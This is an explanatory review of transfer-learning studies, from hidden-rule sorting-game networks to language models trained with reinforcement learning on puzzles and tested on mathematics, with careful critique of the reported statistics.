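The encoding had a huge effect even without transfer. Mathew and colleagues measured learning by M\*, the move at which a network begins its first run of ten allowed moves in a row. These are the median values for networks trained from scratch:

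| Rule | Feature-centric | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest bucket | 273 | 667 |
| Reading order | 1,071 | 689 |
| Colour to bucket | 9,527 | 565 |
| Clockwise | 32,638 | 738 |

The feature-centric network was faster than the object-centric network only on the nearest-bucket rule, which depends on position alone. On the clockwise rule, it needed 44 times as many moves.

### The transfer ratio

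For each first rule, Mathew and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights. They then made three separate training runs on the second rule from each of these networks, which gives 15 runs for each pair of rules. The normalised transfer ratio is

T = (median M\* after training on the first rule) / (median M\* from scratch)

T is below 1 if the network learned the second rule faster than from scratch, and above 1 if it learned the rule more slowly (negative transfer). The share of training saved is 1 − T.

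One of the second rules combines two others, so the player has to take the pieces in reading order and put each one in the nearest bucket. The object-centric network needed a median of 2,478 moves to learn this from scratch. If it needs 500 after training on the two component rules, then T = 500 / 2,478, or about 0.2, close to what the study reports.

The saving is much smaller if the moves spent learning the first two rules are included. From scratch, the object-centric network needs 689 moves to learn reading order and 667 to learn the nearest-bucket rule. Adding the 500 for the combined rule brings the total to about 1,850 moves, a saving of 25 per cent rather than 80. The real saving is probably smaller still, because training on a rule continued until the error rate had also settled.

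Mathew and colleagues point out that the 15 runs are not independent, because each group of three shares a first network. If the results of two runs in the same group have correlation ρ, the 15 runs estimate the average about as precisely as 15 / (1 + 2ρ) independent runs would. This effective number of runs is 15 if ρ = 0 and 5 if ρ = 1. Feature-centric results depended heavily on the first network, so their effective number is probably closer to 5.

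M\* is also a lenient test. A network that gets 70 per cent of its moves right will get ten in a row right within about 115 moves on average. On a rule that requires one piece of each shape in turn, the feature-centric network's median M\* was 2,377 moves, but its average error rate didn't settle below 25 per cent until about game 14,000, at least 127,000 moves in. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the network started to play reasonably well sooner, even if it didn't master the rule any sooner.

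### From one simple rule to another

With the object-centric encoding, positive transfer occurred mostly between rules in the same family. The five bucket-order rules consistently helped one another, as did the four feature rules, and the two quadrant rules helped each other moderately. Learning a bucket-order rule first often slowed the learning of a feature rule, and vice versa.

With the feature-centric encoding, some related rules also helped each other, including two that sort shapes into buckets. But results for the clockwise rule were very irregular. Whether a first rule helped or hurt learning it depended on which of the five networks trained on the first rule the run started from, and training on a quadrant rule first made it much harder to learn. In several cases, networks that had already learned the clockwise rule needed more moves to learn it again than networks starting from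 scratch, which is hard to describe as reusing a rule.

In the shape-sorting game, the first rule puts circles, stars, squares and triangles into buckets 0, 1, 2 and 3. Going by the study's naming scheme, the second puts squares, circles, triangles and stars into those buckets, in that order. No shape keeps its bucket, so every answer the network learned for the first rule is wrong for the second. The transfer gain must come from something else, most likely from having learned to look at shape and ignore position. The tasks still overlap, because both rules depend on shape, but this overlap is more abstract than shared answers.

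The unrelated rules serve as a rough contrast task. They use the same boards, buckets and rewards, so they give the network just as much general practice at the game. Since object-centric networks often did worse after training on them, general practice can't explain the gains between rules in the same family.

Mathew and colleagues also interpret the strong interference as a sign that the object-centric network had learned abstract relations. I find this less convincing, because a network that is very confident in any habit, even a narrow one, will need many penalties to unlearn it.

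Mathew and colleagues also grouped the rules in two ways, by how much each one gained from earlier rules and by how much it affected later ones. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.633 for the object-centric encoding and 0.168 for the feature-centric one. They take this as evidence that transfer is more orderly with object-centric inputs.

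That may be true, but this analysis used the number of moves saved, not the ratio. Feature-centric baselines for simple rules range from 273 to 32,638 moves, so the clockwise rule can dominate the grouping just because it takes so long to learn. Object-centric baselines don't have this problem because they only range from 565 to 829 moves. Mathew and colleagues also had to fill in values for pairs of rules they hadn't tested. Repeating the analysis with ratios would show how much of the difference remains.

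### Rules made of two simpler ones

Learning both reading order and nearest bucket before their combination gave a ratio of about 0.2 with the object-centric encoding. With the feature-centric encoding, most ratios stayed close to 1.

The second combined rule gave a different picture. Here the player has to put a red piece into bucket 0, a blue one into 1, a black one into 2 and a yellow one into 3, and then start again with red. The approximate ratios were:

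| Training before the combined rule | Feature-centric | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matching and bucket order | strong gain | 0.5 |
| Colour matching only | 0.13 | gain |
| Bucket order only | weak gain | above 1.7 |
| Unrelated rules only | mostly 1.2 to 1.8 | above 3 in several cases |

Colour matching alone gave the feature-centric network a larger proportional gain than both components gave the object-centric one. This goes against the study's general conclusion that object-centric networks gain more from related rules. The likely reason is that colour matching is very slow to learn with the feature-centric encoding, so a network that already knows it skips most of the training that one starting from scratch would need.

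Bucket order alone sped up learning with one encoding and slowed it down with the other. The logic of the rules doesn't predict this. Suppose eight pieces are left, two of each colour, and the next move must put a red piece into bucket 0. A random move is right 2 times in 32. A player who knows only which bucket each colour belongs in is right 2 times in 8, and so is a player who knows only which bucket comes next. The two components are equally useful to a player who can apply them, but the object-centric network benefited from only one.

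The order of training also matters. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, found that networks trained on an extra rule after both components lost much of the benefit. They learned the combined rule about as slowly as networks that had seen only one component, probably because the extra training had overwritten part of what they knew.

With hundreds of comparisons and few runs, some of these ratios will be flukes. Mathew and colleagues say they can't attach a confidence level to any of their conclusions.

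### Human players

The 2026 study includes games played by people. Mathew and colleagues used these games to test whether a program could use the sequence of allowed and refused moves to identify players who had help from a bot. The study doesn't measure whether learning one rule helped people learn another.

Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, recruited about 25 people for each rule. Each person played three to seven games with only one rule, so this experiment couldn't measure transfer either. Gallos (2026), in *Objective Metrics for AI Assurance*, states that transfer works differently in people and AI systems, but gives no figures. Figures would be useful because people presumably see pieces as objects, so the object-centric encoding might match human transfer more closely.

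### What counts as a new position

The encoding also determines how far a network has to generalise. In the 2025 paper, Mathew and colleagues trained networks with pieces only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern, then tested them with pieces anywhere. If new positions make no difference, about 50 per cent of all errors should occur in the test. For the rules that match colours or shapes to buckets, the share was about 90 per cent with the feature-centric encoding. With the object-centric encoding, it was between 49 and 55 per cent for most rules.

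In the feature-centric network, each cell has its own input digits and its own four outputs. For an unused cell, the digits were always 0 in training and the network never chose the outputs, so it could not learn what to do there. The object-centric network faced the same boards, but it had already seen every column and every row in training, and only the combination was new. Even so, 65 per cent of its errors in the new-position test were on the quadrant rules, which depend only on position.

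Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found an equally large effect of encoding in 13 Atari video games. They gave one transformer each object's position on the screen and another its position relative to an anchor object, usually the player's character. The transformer given relative positions had an average score of 1.10, where 1 is about human level, compared with 0.54 for the other. On altered versions of the games, it lost 4 per cent of its score, while the other lost 30 per cent. The altered games tested robustness to changes within one game, which is closely related to transfer between rules but not the same.

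The same change raised the score of a simpler network without a transformer only from 0.62 to 0.77. The benefit of an encoding therefore depends on the network, so a transfer gain measured with one network and encoding may not carry over to another combination, even if the rules are the same.

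## Language models trained on puzzles and tested on mathematics

The sorting-game networks transferred between rules of a single game, but researchers have tested pretrained language models on a much bigger jump, from logic puzzles to competition mathematics. In the most careful of these studies, training on puzzles alone raised the share of very hard mathematics problems that a model could solve within 32 tries from 16% to 36%. This gain is very probably real. There is much less evidence that it comes from reasoning operations that puzzles and mathematics share, mainly because the model first learned from the written solutions of a stronger model that was already good at mathematics.

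### Learning from checkable answers

These studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, often eight, and a program checks each one. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the right answers more probable. Puzzles suit this method because a program can generate any number of them and check every answer.

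In a widely used version called GRPO, the strength of the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the rest of its group:

adjustment for answer i = (reward of i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can therefore only strengthen solutions the model already sometimes finds.

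### Two results from 2025

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true. So Zoey is the knave and Oliver is the knight.

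The model's average accuracy on these puzzles rose from 19 to 89 per cent. On puzzles with eight people, more than in any training puzzle, it rose from 1 to 67 per cent. Scores also improved on two American mathematics competitions, by 125 per cent on AIME and by 38 per cent on the easier AMC. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 4 to 9 per cent would count as 125 per cent.

Xie and colleagues compared the trained model only with its starting point, so other kinds of training might have helped as much. They also rewarded the model for writing its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Kabra and colleagues found that a reward for format alone greatly improved a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but Xie and colleagues didn't test the effect of a format-only reward on mathematics.

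Answers grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) during training, so the model might have improved just by writing more. To test this, Xie and colleagues compared two models trained with different settings. One improved while its answers got slightly shorter, and the other's answers grew without any improvement. This is fairly good evidence that longer answers alone don't improve performance on the puzzles. But the comparison didn't cover mathematics, where the starting model may have had more unused knowledge that longer answers could help it apply.

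*Enigmata* (2025) describes a much larger collection, with 36 types of puzzle. The researchers first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then used reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.6 to 62.0 per cent after the first stage and was 60.6 per cent after the second.

Half of the training problems in both stages were mathematics, and the second stage included AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The researchers did not train a model on the mathematics alone, so the 44-point rise is almost no evidence about the effect of the puzzles. They also report seeing no general benefit from puzzles at this size.

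A better comparison used a larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking, and added 20,000 puzzles to its usual reinforcement learning data. Scores rose by 0.8 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, 1.9 on the 2025 AIME, 0.4 on a harder mathematics set and 0.8 on graduate-level science questions. The baseline is fair, but the gains are tiny. An AIME year has 30 problems, so 1.9 points is a little over half a problem, and two training runs on identical data could easily differ by that much.

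*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the checkers for two puzzle types accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, and that the crossword puzzles contained made-up filler letters. Training on the original data would sometimes have penalized correct reasoning, which could have hidden some transfer.

### Training on puzzles only

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, removed mathematics from both stages. They started with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with 7 billion weights that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The training used four types of grid puzzle:

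- Bridges: connect numbered islands with the right number of bridges.
- Pattern: shade cells to match the clues for each row and column.
- Undead: place monsters so that the right number are visible along lines that mirrors reflect.
- Galaxies: divide a grid into symmetrical regions.

Because the starting model solved none of the test puzzles, reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to reward, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then ran two versions of reinforcement learning, each starting from the fine-tuned model. The plain version rewarded correct and partly correct boards and gave a small extra reward for format. The other added a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

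To calculate the bonus, they measured how improbable each token of a solution was according to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and averaged the 100 most surprising tokens. They used only these because the average over a whole solution, which can run to 25,000 tokens, hardly differs between solutions. They then computed

reward = usual reward + 0.1 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a solution's surprise exceeds the average for correct solutions to the same puzzle, limited to between −2 and 2. Suppose that three correct solutions have surprise scores of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.7. The average is 3.3 and the standard deviation about 0.29, so the rewards change by −0.10, −0.03 and +0.14. Wrong solutions get no bonus, however strange they are.

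The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 olympiad-level problems. This table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved at least once in 32 tries:

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned on puzzle solutions | Plain reinforcement learning | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlymMATH-Hard | 16.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| OlymMATH-Easy | 33.9 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 34.0 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.7 |
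| OMEGA, combined topics | 44 | 56 | 56 | 60 |
| OMEGA, unfamiliar approach needed | 31 | 43 | 42 | 45 |

OMEGA is a set of artificial mathematics problems. On one part of it, which contains more complex versions of structured problems, the model trained with the bonus scored 54.5 per cent and the fine-tuned model scored 48.5 per cent. On HMMT, a set of 123 competition problems, they scored 49.6 and 46.3 per cent, a difference of four problems.

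Fine-tuning produced most of the gain on every test in the table except OlymMATH-Hard. Reinforcement learning with the bonus then raised the score on OlymMATH-Hard, the source of the headline result, by 13 points, and changed the scores on the other tests by between −1 and +6 points.

### One try and thirty-two tries

The scores in the table are pass@32. If a model has probability p of solving a particular problem on each try, then

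pass@k for that problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the overall score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. On OlymMATH-Hard it hardly moved, going from 1.5 per cent for the starting model to 2.7 after fine-tuning, 2.8 after plain reinforcement learning and 3.2 with the bonus.

In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

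where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer among 32, pass@8 is 25 per cent and pass@32 is 100 per cent. So when n and k are both 32, a single success counts as much as 32 successes.

Pass@32 depends on reliability as well as on which problems the model can solve at all. If the model's probability of solving a problem rises from 2 to 5 per cent per try, its pass@32 on that problem rises from 48 to 81 per cent, even though it could already solve the problem. Maniparambil and colleagues treat pass@1 as a mixture of the two, but pass@32 as a measure only of which problems the model can solve.

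The number of problems solved depended heavily on single correct answers. Each model had 32 tries at each of 100 problems, or 3,200 answers, of which 86 were correct for the fine-tuned model, 91 after plain reinforcement learning and 104 with the bonus. Plain reinforcement learning solved six more problems than the fine-tuned model with only five more correct answers. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the plain version did not, with 24 correct answers across them, so it solved at least eight of them exactly once. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 32 has a 36 per cent chance of going unsolved in any set of 32 tries, so the list of solved problems would probably look quite different if the researchers sampled again.

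The standard error formula from the picture puzzles gives, for the step from 23 to 29 per cent,

√( 0.23 × 0.77/100 + 0.29 × 0.71/100 ) ≈ 0.062

or 6.2 points, about as large as the gain. For the rise from 16 to 36, it gives 6.0 points, so the gain is 3.3 standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 32 points. The whole sequence of training almost certainly helped on problems like these, but none of the three steps is clearly distinguishable from zero by itself.

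Comparing the models problem by problem is more precise. There were 20 problems that both versions of reinforcement learning solved and 55 that neither solved. Of the 25 problems that only one version solved, the version with the bonus solved 16 and the plain version solved 9. If the bonus made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

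Fine-tuning and plain reinforcement learning had only 13 solved problems in common, so the increase from 23 to 29 consists of 16 problems gained and 10 lost. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret the increase as new problems becoming solvable, but some of both the gains and the losses are presumably luck.

Model selection could also inflate the scores. The researchers saved several checkpoints during training and reported the best, and for the run with the bonus they chose the one that did best at mathematics. They seem to have trained each version only once at full scale, so there is no measure of how much the result varies between runs.

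Maniparambil and colleagues' counts of problems gained and lost don't match their scores. They say that the final model newly solves 29 problems and loses 5 compared with the starting model, a net gain of 24, but the score rises from 16 to 36, a gain of 20. Compared with the fine-tuned model, they count 24 gained and 9 lost, a net gain of 15, but the scores give 13.

The most likely explanation is that they counted problems whose success rate changed by more than a noise threshold, since both counts accompany a plot that marks those problems in colour. By that measure, a problem that went from one correct answer in 32 to six could count as gained, although the starting model had already solved it.

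The paper doesn't confirm this, and inconsistent scoring may also contribute. One of its tables lists no correct answers for the starting model, although a pass@1 of 1.5 per cent implies 48. The 20-point rise is more reliable because a separate count of 20 shared problems and 16 new ones also gives a final score of 36.

### New solutions or more frequent ones

The use of many tries comes from a dispute that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, and gave each one up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models were far better on the first try, but the untrained ones caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. These are the scores of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on 821 mathematics problems,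 in per cent:

| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones. They also checked some of the reasoning by hand, because a model can guess a right answer if it has enough tries. For five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge, the untrained model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning.

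Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the fall in total pass@256 hides real gains. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries is practically certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. They found that some problems the untrained model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. On difficult tests, training only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries raised pass@256 above the untrained model's score.

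Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to problems that the untrained model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no success. Those groups do nothing to reinforce the rare solution, while training on other problems changes the shared weights. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary training, though Zhou claims only that this preserves existing solutions. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) does claim to extend the range of problems a model can solve. It used guidance from a teacher and found gains in pass@k at every k up to 256.

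The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It completes the solution 0.12 per cent of the time, and its pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, is 4 per cent. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, pass@32 becomes 75 per cent. The model has learned no new kind of step, but within 32 attempts it now usually solves a problem that it rarely solved before.

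Maniparambil and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Yue and colleagues, although they present it as a contrast. The curves of trained and untrained models begin to cross at around 32 tries, so a test with 256 or 1,024 tries might have given a different ranking. Maniparambil and colleagues' first training stage is also distillation (learning from a stronger model's written solutions), not reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did increase the number of solvable problems at every number of tries they tested, so they would predict the rise from 16 to 23. Only the later rise to 29 or 36 is in tension with their finding.

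### What rose and fell in the reasoning

To find out what the puzzles had taught the model to do, Maniparambil and colleagues split each answer into pieces of roughly 80 to 250 tokens and gave each piece one of nine labels. The most important were "hypothesise" (make a tentative claim to test), "compute", "check" (test a result against the constraints) and "backtrack" (reject an approach and return to an earlier point). Two large language models labelled 35,000 pieces, agreeing on 86 per cent of a test sample. A smaller model trained on these labels then labelled the rest, with an average F1 score of 0.80 against the larger models' labels.

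The table gives averages per answer on OlymMATH-Hard. The last column is the longest unbroken run of computing, checking and setting up notation:

| Model | Hypothesise | Backtrack | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned on puzzle solutions | 2.02 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.59 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| With the bonus | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

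Fine-tuning introduced nearly all of these steps and raised checks from 0.1 to 4.0 per answer. Plain reinforcement learning then raised computing steps from 4.6 to 8.1 and checks to 5.6, but cut hypothesising by 70 per cent and backtracking by 80 per cent. The first approach is usually right on the training puzzles, so abandoning it rarely helps. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and hypothesising to about 60 per cent of its earlier level.

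One problem asks for the minimum of (2 + 5y)(3x + z)(x + 3y)(2z + 5)/(xyz) for positive x, y and z. Applying a standard inequality to each bracket gives a lower bound of 480. Reaching it would require 2 = 5y, x = 3y and z = 3x, so z = 3.6. But it would also require 2z = 5, so z = 2.5. After plain reinforcement learning, the model wrote out this contradiction in one answer and still gave 480. The model trained with the bonus first assumed that x = y = z, which gives 784. It then showed that this point could not be the minimum, dropped the assumption and found the right answer, 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

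The example is real but unrepresentative, because the researchers picked it for its visible backtracking. Among the 512 answers to the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, 11 contained a recovery pattern combining hypothesising and backtracking. The pattern occurred in 3 of the 24 correct answers and 8 of the 488 wrong ones, so it was about eight times as common in correct answers. But since only 3 correct answers contained it, recovering from a wrong start can directly explain at most 3 of the 16 extra problems, unless the labels missed many cases.

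Maniparambil and colleagues report that after plain reinforcement learning, the longest runs averaged 10.0 steps in correct answers and 14.5 in wrong ones, and they conclude that the model wasted effort on failing approaches. But these figures are inconsistent with the table's average of 6.6 over all answers, because the overall average must lie between 10.0 and 14.5.

### Shared operations or something narrower

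Maniparambil and colleagues reason that because the training included no mathematics problems, any transfer must reflect changes to operations that puzzles and mathematics share. This doesn't follow, for three reasons.

The most serious objection concerns the teacher model. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and code, so their approach to puzzles probably owes a lot to mathematics. The fine-tuned model copied this approach closely. On puzzles, computing made up 18.3 per cent of its steps and checking 23.3 per cent, compared with 17.9 and 23.4 per cent for the teacher. The training data contained no mathematics problems, but it may well have contained mathematical habits of reasoning, which the model then applied to mathematics. Most of the gain on the 2025 AIME came from fine-tuning, which raised pass@1 from 9.4 to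 27.0 per cent, while reinforcement learning added at most 2.6 points.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning on solutions to the same puzzles from a source that had never learned mathematics, such as a conventional puzzle-solving program that writes out its steps. If the gain from fine-tuning remained, the teacher's mathematical background would matter much less.

Longer answers may also explain part of the gain. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model's answers had 2.8 labelled pieces on average and the fine-tuned model's had 19.6, so the fine-tuned model wrote about seven times as much in the same number of tries. A fairer comparison would make the starting model write longer answers, or give it about 224 tries for every 32 given to the fine-tuned model. Extra tries could matter a great deal, because the untrained model in the experiments by Yue and colleagues went from 10 to 69 per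 cent with 256 tries. Length is less of a problem when comparing the two versions of reinforcement learning, because the version with the bonus scored higher even though its longest runs of working steps were shorter.

Finally, the starting model already knew mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, so that improvements would reflect better search and checking rather than new mathematical content. The choice is sensible for that purpose, but it does nothing to rule out earlier knowledge as the explanation for the gains. Testing that explanation requires comparing puzzles with other sources of training. This study trained only on puzzles, whereas *When Domains Interact* (2026) compares four sources, and other researchers have tried random rewards.

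The puzzle results fit poorly with the simple explanation that models get better at mathematics because they get better at puzzles. Plain reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the four puzzle types from 32 to 64 per cent, but pass@1 on OlymMATH-Hard only rose from 2.7 to 2.8. The version with the bonus was worse at puzzles, at 57 per cent, but had the higher pass@32 in mathematics. What transferred may be a tendency to try different approaches, which is useful in both subjects but much less specific than a rule.

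A contrast task could distinguish between these possibilities for the reinforcement learning stage. Researchers could keep the puzzles, the answer format and the starting model the same, but reward boards that match a randomly chosen solution instead of the correct one. They would also need to match the share of rewarded answers so that both models got equally strong training. If pass@32 in mathematics rose as much as it did with rewards for correct solutions, the logic of the puzzles would not be the cause.

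## Why training on almost anything raised mathematics scores

*When Domains Interact* trained copies of the same language model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested each copy on all four, a comparison missing from Maniparambil and colleagues' puzzle-only study. Every kind of training raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points, while training on mathematics had little effect on logic or puzzle scores. Most likely, the model could already solve many of the mathematics problems, and almost any training of this kind made it do so more often. Experiments with random rewards support this explanation, and there is good evidence that some models had also seen the test problems before.

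### Four subjects, each tested on all four

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights and had been pretrained but not yet trained to answer questions in a conversation. For each subject, the researchers trained the model on 5,000 problems using reinforcement learning with GRPO, sampling eight answers per problem. The logic problems were knights and knaves, and the puzzles came from Enigmata. The mathematics test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and the science test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The logic and puzzle tests used new problems of the same types as in training.

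This table shows how many points each test score rose between the first and last steps of training:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Measured as shares of the in-domain gain, the results are very lopsided. Logic training recovered 24.2 / 25.7, or 94 per cent, of the gain in mathematics, but mathematics training recovered only 9.0 / 76.6, or 12 per cent, of the gain in logic. These are all the shares, in per cent:

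| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 33 | 12 | 14 |
| Science | 81 | – | 5 | 9 |
| Logic | 94 | 49 | – | 13 |
| Puzzles | 71 | 68 | 17 | – |

The 94 per cent figure is somewhat high. All four runs began with the same model, but its first recorded mathematics score was 36.4 in the logic run and 40.6 in the mathematics run. If we use the average starting score of 39.8 for every run, logic training recovers 79 per cent, less than the 86 per cent that science training recovers.

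The science gains need even more caution, because they may have nothing to do with scientific reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25 per cent, but the model started at 8 to 11. It must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 per cent, and after logic 21.5, which is still worse than guessing.

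### Why a shared rule doesn't predict this pattern

Training on mathematics barely improved logic. If logic training had helped with mathematics because both need the same rule, such as following an assumption until it leads to a contradiction, then training on mathematics should have strengthened that rule and improved logic too, since it rewards correct answers that depend on the rule.

One reply is that transfer can work in only one direction. Knights-and-knaves puzzles might teach a skill that mathematics needs but require a habit that mathematics problems don't teach, such as checking every combination of liars and truth-tellers. This could explain the result for logic and mathematics, but not why training on science or puzzles raised the mathematics score almost as much. For that, all the other subjects would have to contain the rules that mathematics needs, and none could contain the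 rules that logic needs.

The model's earlier knowledge explains the pattern more simply, because the gain would then depend mostly on the subject of the test. In an invented example, a model knows enough to solve 65 per cent of mathematics problems but solves only 40 per cent, because it often stops too early or puts the answer in the wrong place. For logic puzzles, the figures are 30 and 21 per cent. Training that only fixes these habits can add up to 25 points in mathematics but at most 9 in logic, whatever the subject of the training.

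The researchers suggest a similar explanation. They think Qwen3-4B-Base saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining, less science, and few logic problems or puzzles. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of this exposure from the effects of overlapping knowledge or the way training proceeds.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same untrained model on the same 500 problems in two formats. The model scored 37.6 per cent when each problem was wrapped in the chat template, the set of markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and 68.0 per cent without it. In *When Domains Interact*, the model's starting scores were similar to the score with the template, and its score of 66.3 after training on mathematics was slightly below the score without it. The studies may have differed in other settings, but it's quite possible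 that most of the 25.7-point gain came from learning to cope with an unfamiliar format.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry with ordinary chat prompts, which have even less in common with mathematics than logic puzzles do. Reinforcement learning on these prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, raised mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on checkable answers didn't produce the same gains in open-ended conversation.

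### Order, mixing and two sets of scores

*When Domains Interact* reports two mathematics scores for the model trained only on mathematics, 66.3 and 82.8 per cent. The lower score comes from logs recorded during training, as does the matrix above. The higher one is a final accuracy, apparently from a separate test. All the final mathematics accuracies are multiples of 0.04 per cent, as they would be if the model answered each of the 500 problems five times.

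The paper doesn't explain the gap. The length of training may have varied, since the main text gives 15 passes through the data and the listed settings give 6. But longer training is unlikely to explain why mathematics is 16 points higher in the second set while logic (88.1 against 97.7) and puzzles (20.2 against 29.0) are lower. The prompts or the grading probably differed too. Without a starting score for the second test, we can't calculate gains from it or check whether logic training would still recover 94 per cent. If 82.8 is comparable with the untrained model's 68.0, training on mathematics taught the model something beyond the format.

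The final scores do allow comparisons between orders of training. For mathematics and science, the order mattered a lot:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The tested subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

When the model trained on science and then mathematics, its science score returned to the guessing level, possibly because science training had taught it how to answer multiple-choice questions and mathematics training undid this. Science training also lowered the logic score, by 5.1 points when it came after logic training and by 7.6 when it came before. Puzzle scores changed by less than 2 points in every two-subject sequence.

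The researchers then trained on three subjects, either in sequence or mixed together:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested subject only | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Mixing gave the best average, with a transfer gain of 7.2 points in logic and negative transfer of 2.3 points in mathematics. The logic gain is weak evidence because it is smaller than the 9.6-point difference between the logic-only model's two sets of scores, and the listed settings include only one random seed. When puzzles replaced logic, mixing raised the average by only 0.6 points. The large losses from training on the subjects in a bad order are more convincing. They suggest that each subject trained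 habits that the next could overwrite, which would be unexpected if all the subjects were building a common reasoning skill.

### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out what a model already knows, the rewards might not need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose pretraining emphasised mathematics, and changed only the rule for rewarding an answer. It started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 and improved with every rule:

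| Rule | What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box the prompt asked for | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74 per cent of the gain that correct rewards did. Changing the probability of a reward to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 gave gains of 15 to 20 points, though scores rose at different speeds. With a probability of zero, every answer got the same reward and scores did not change.

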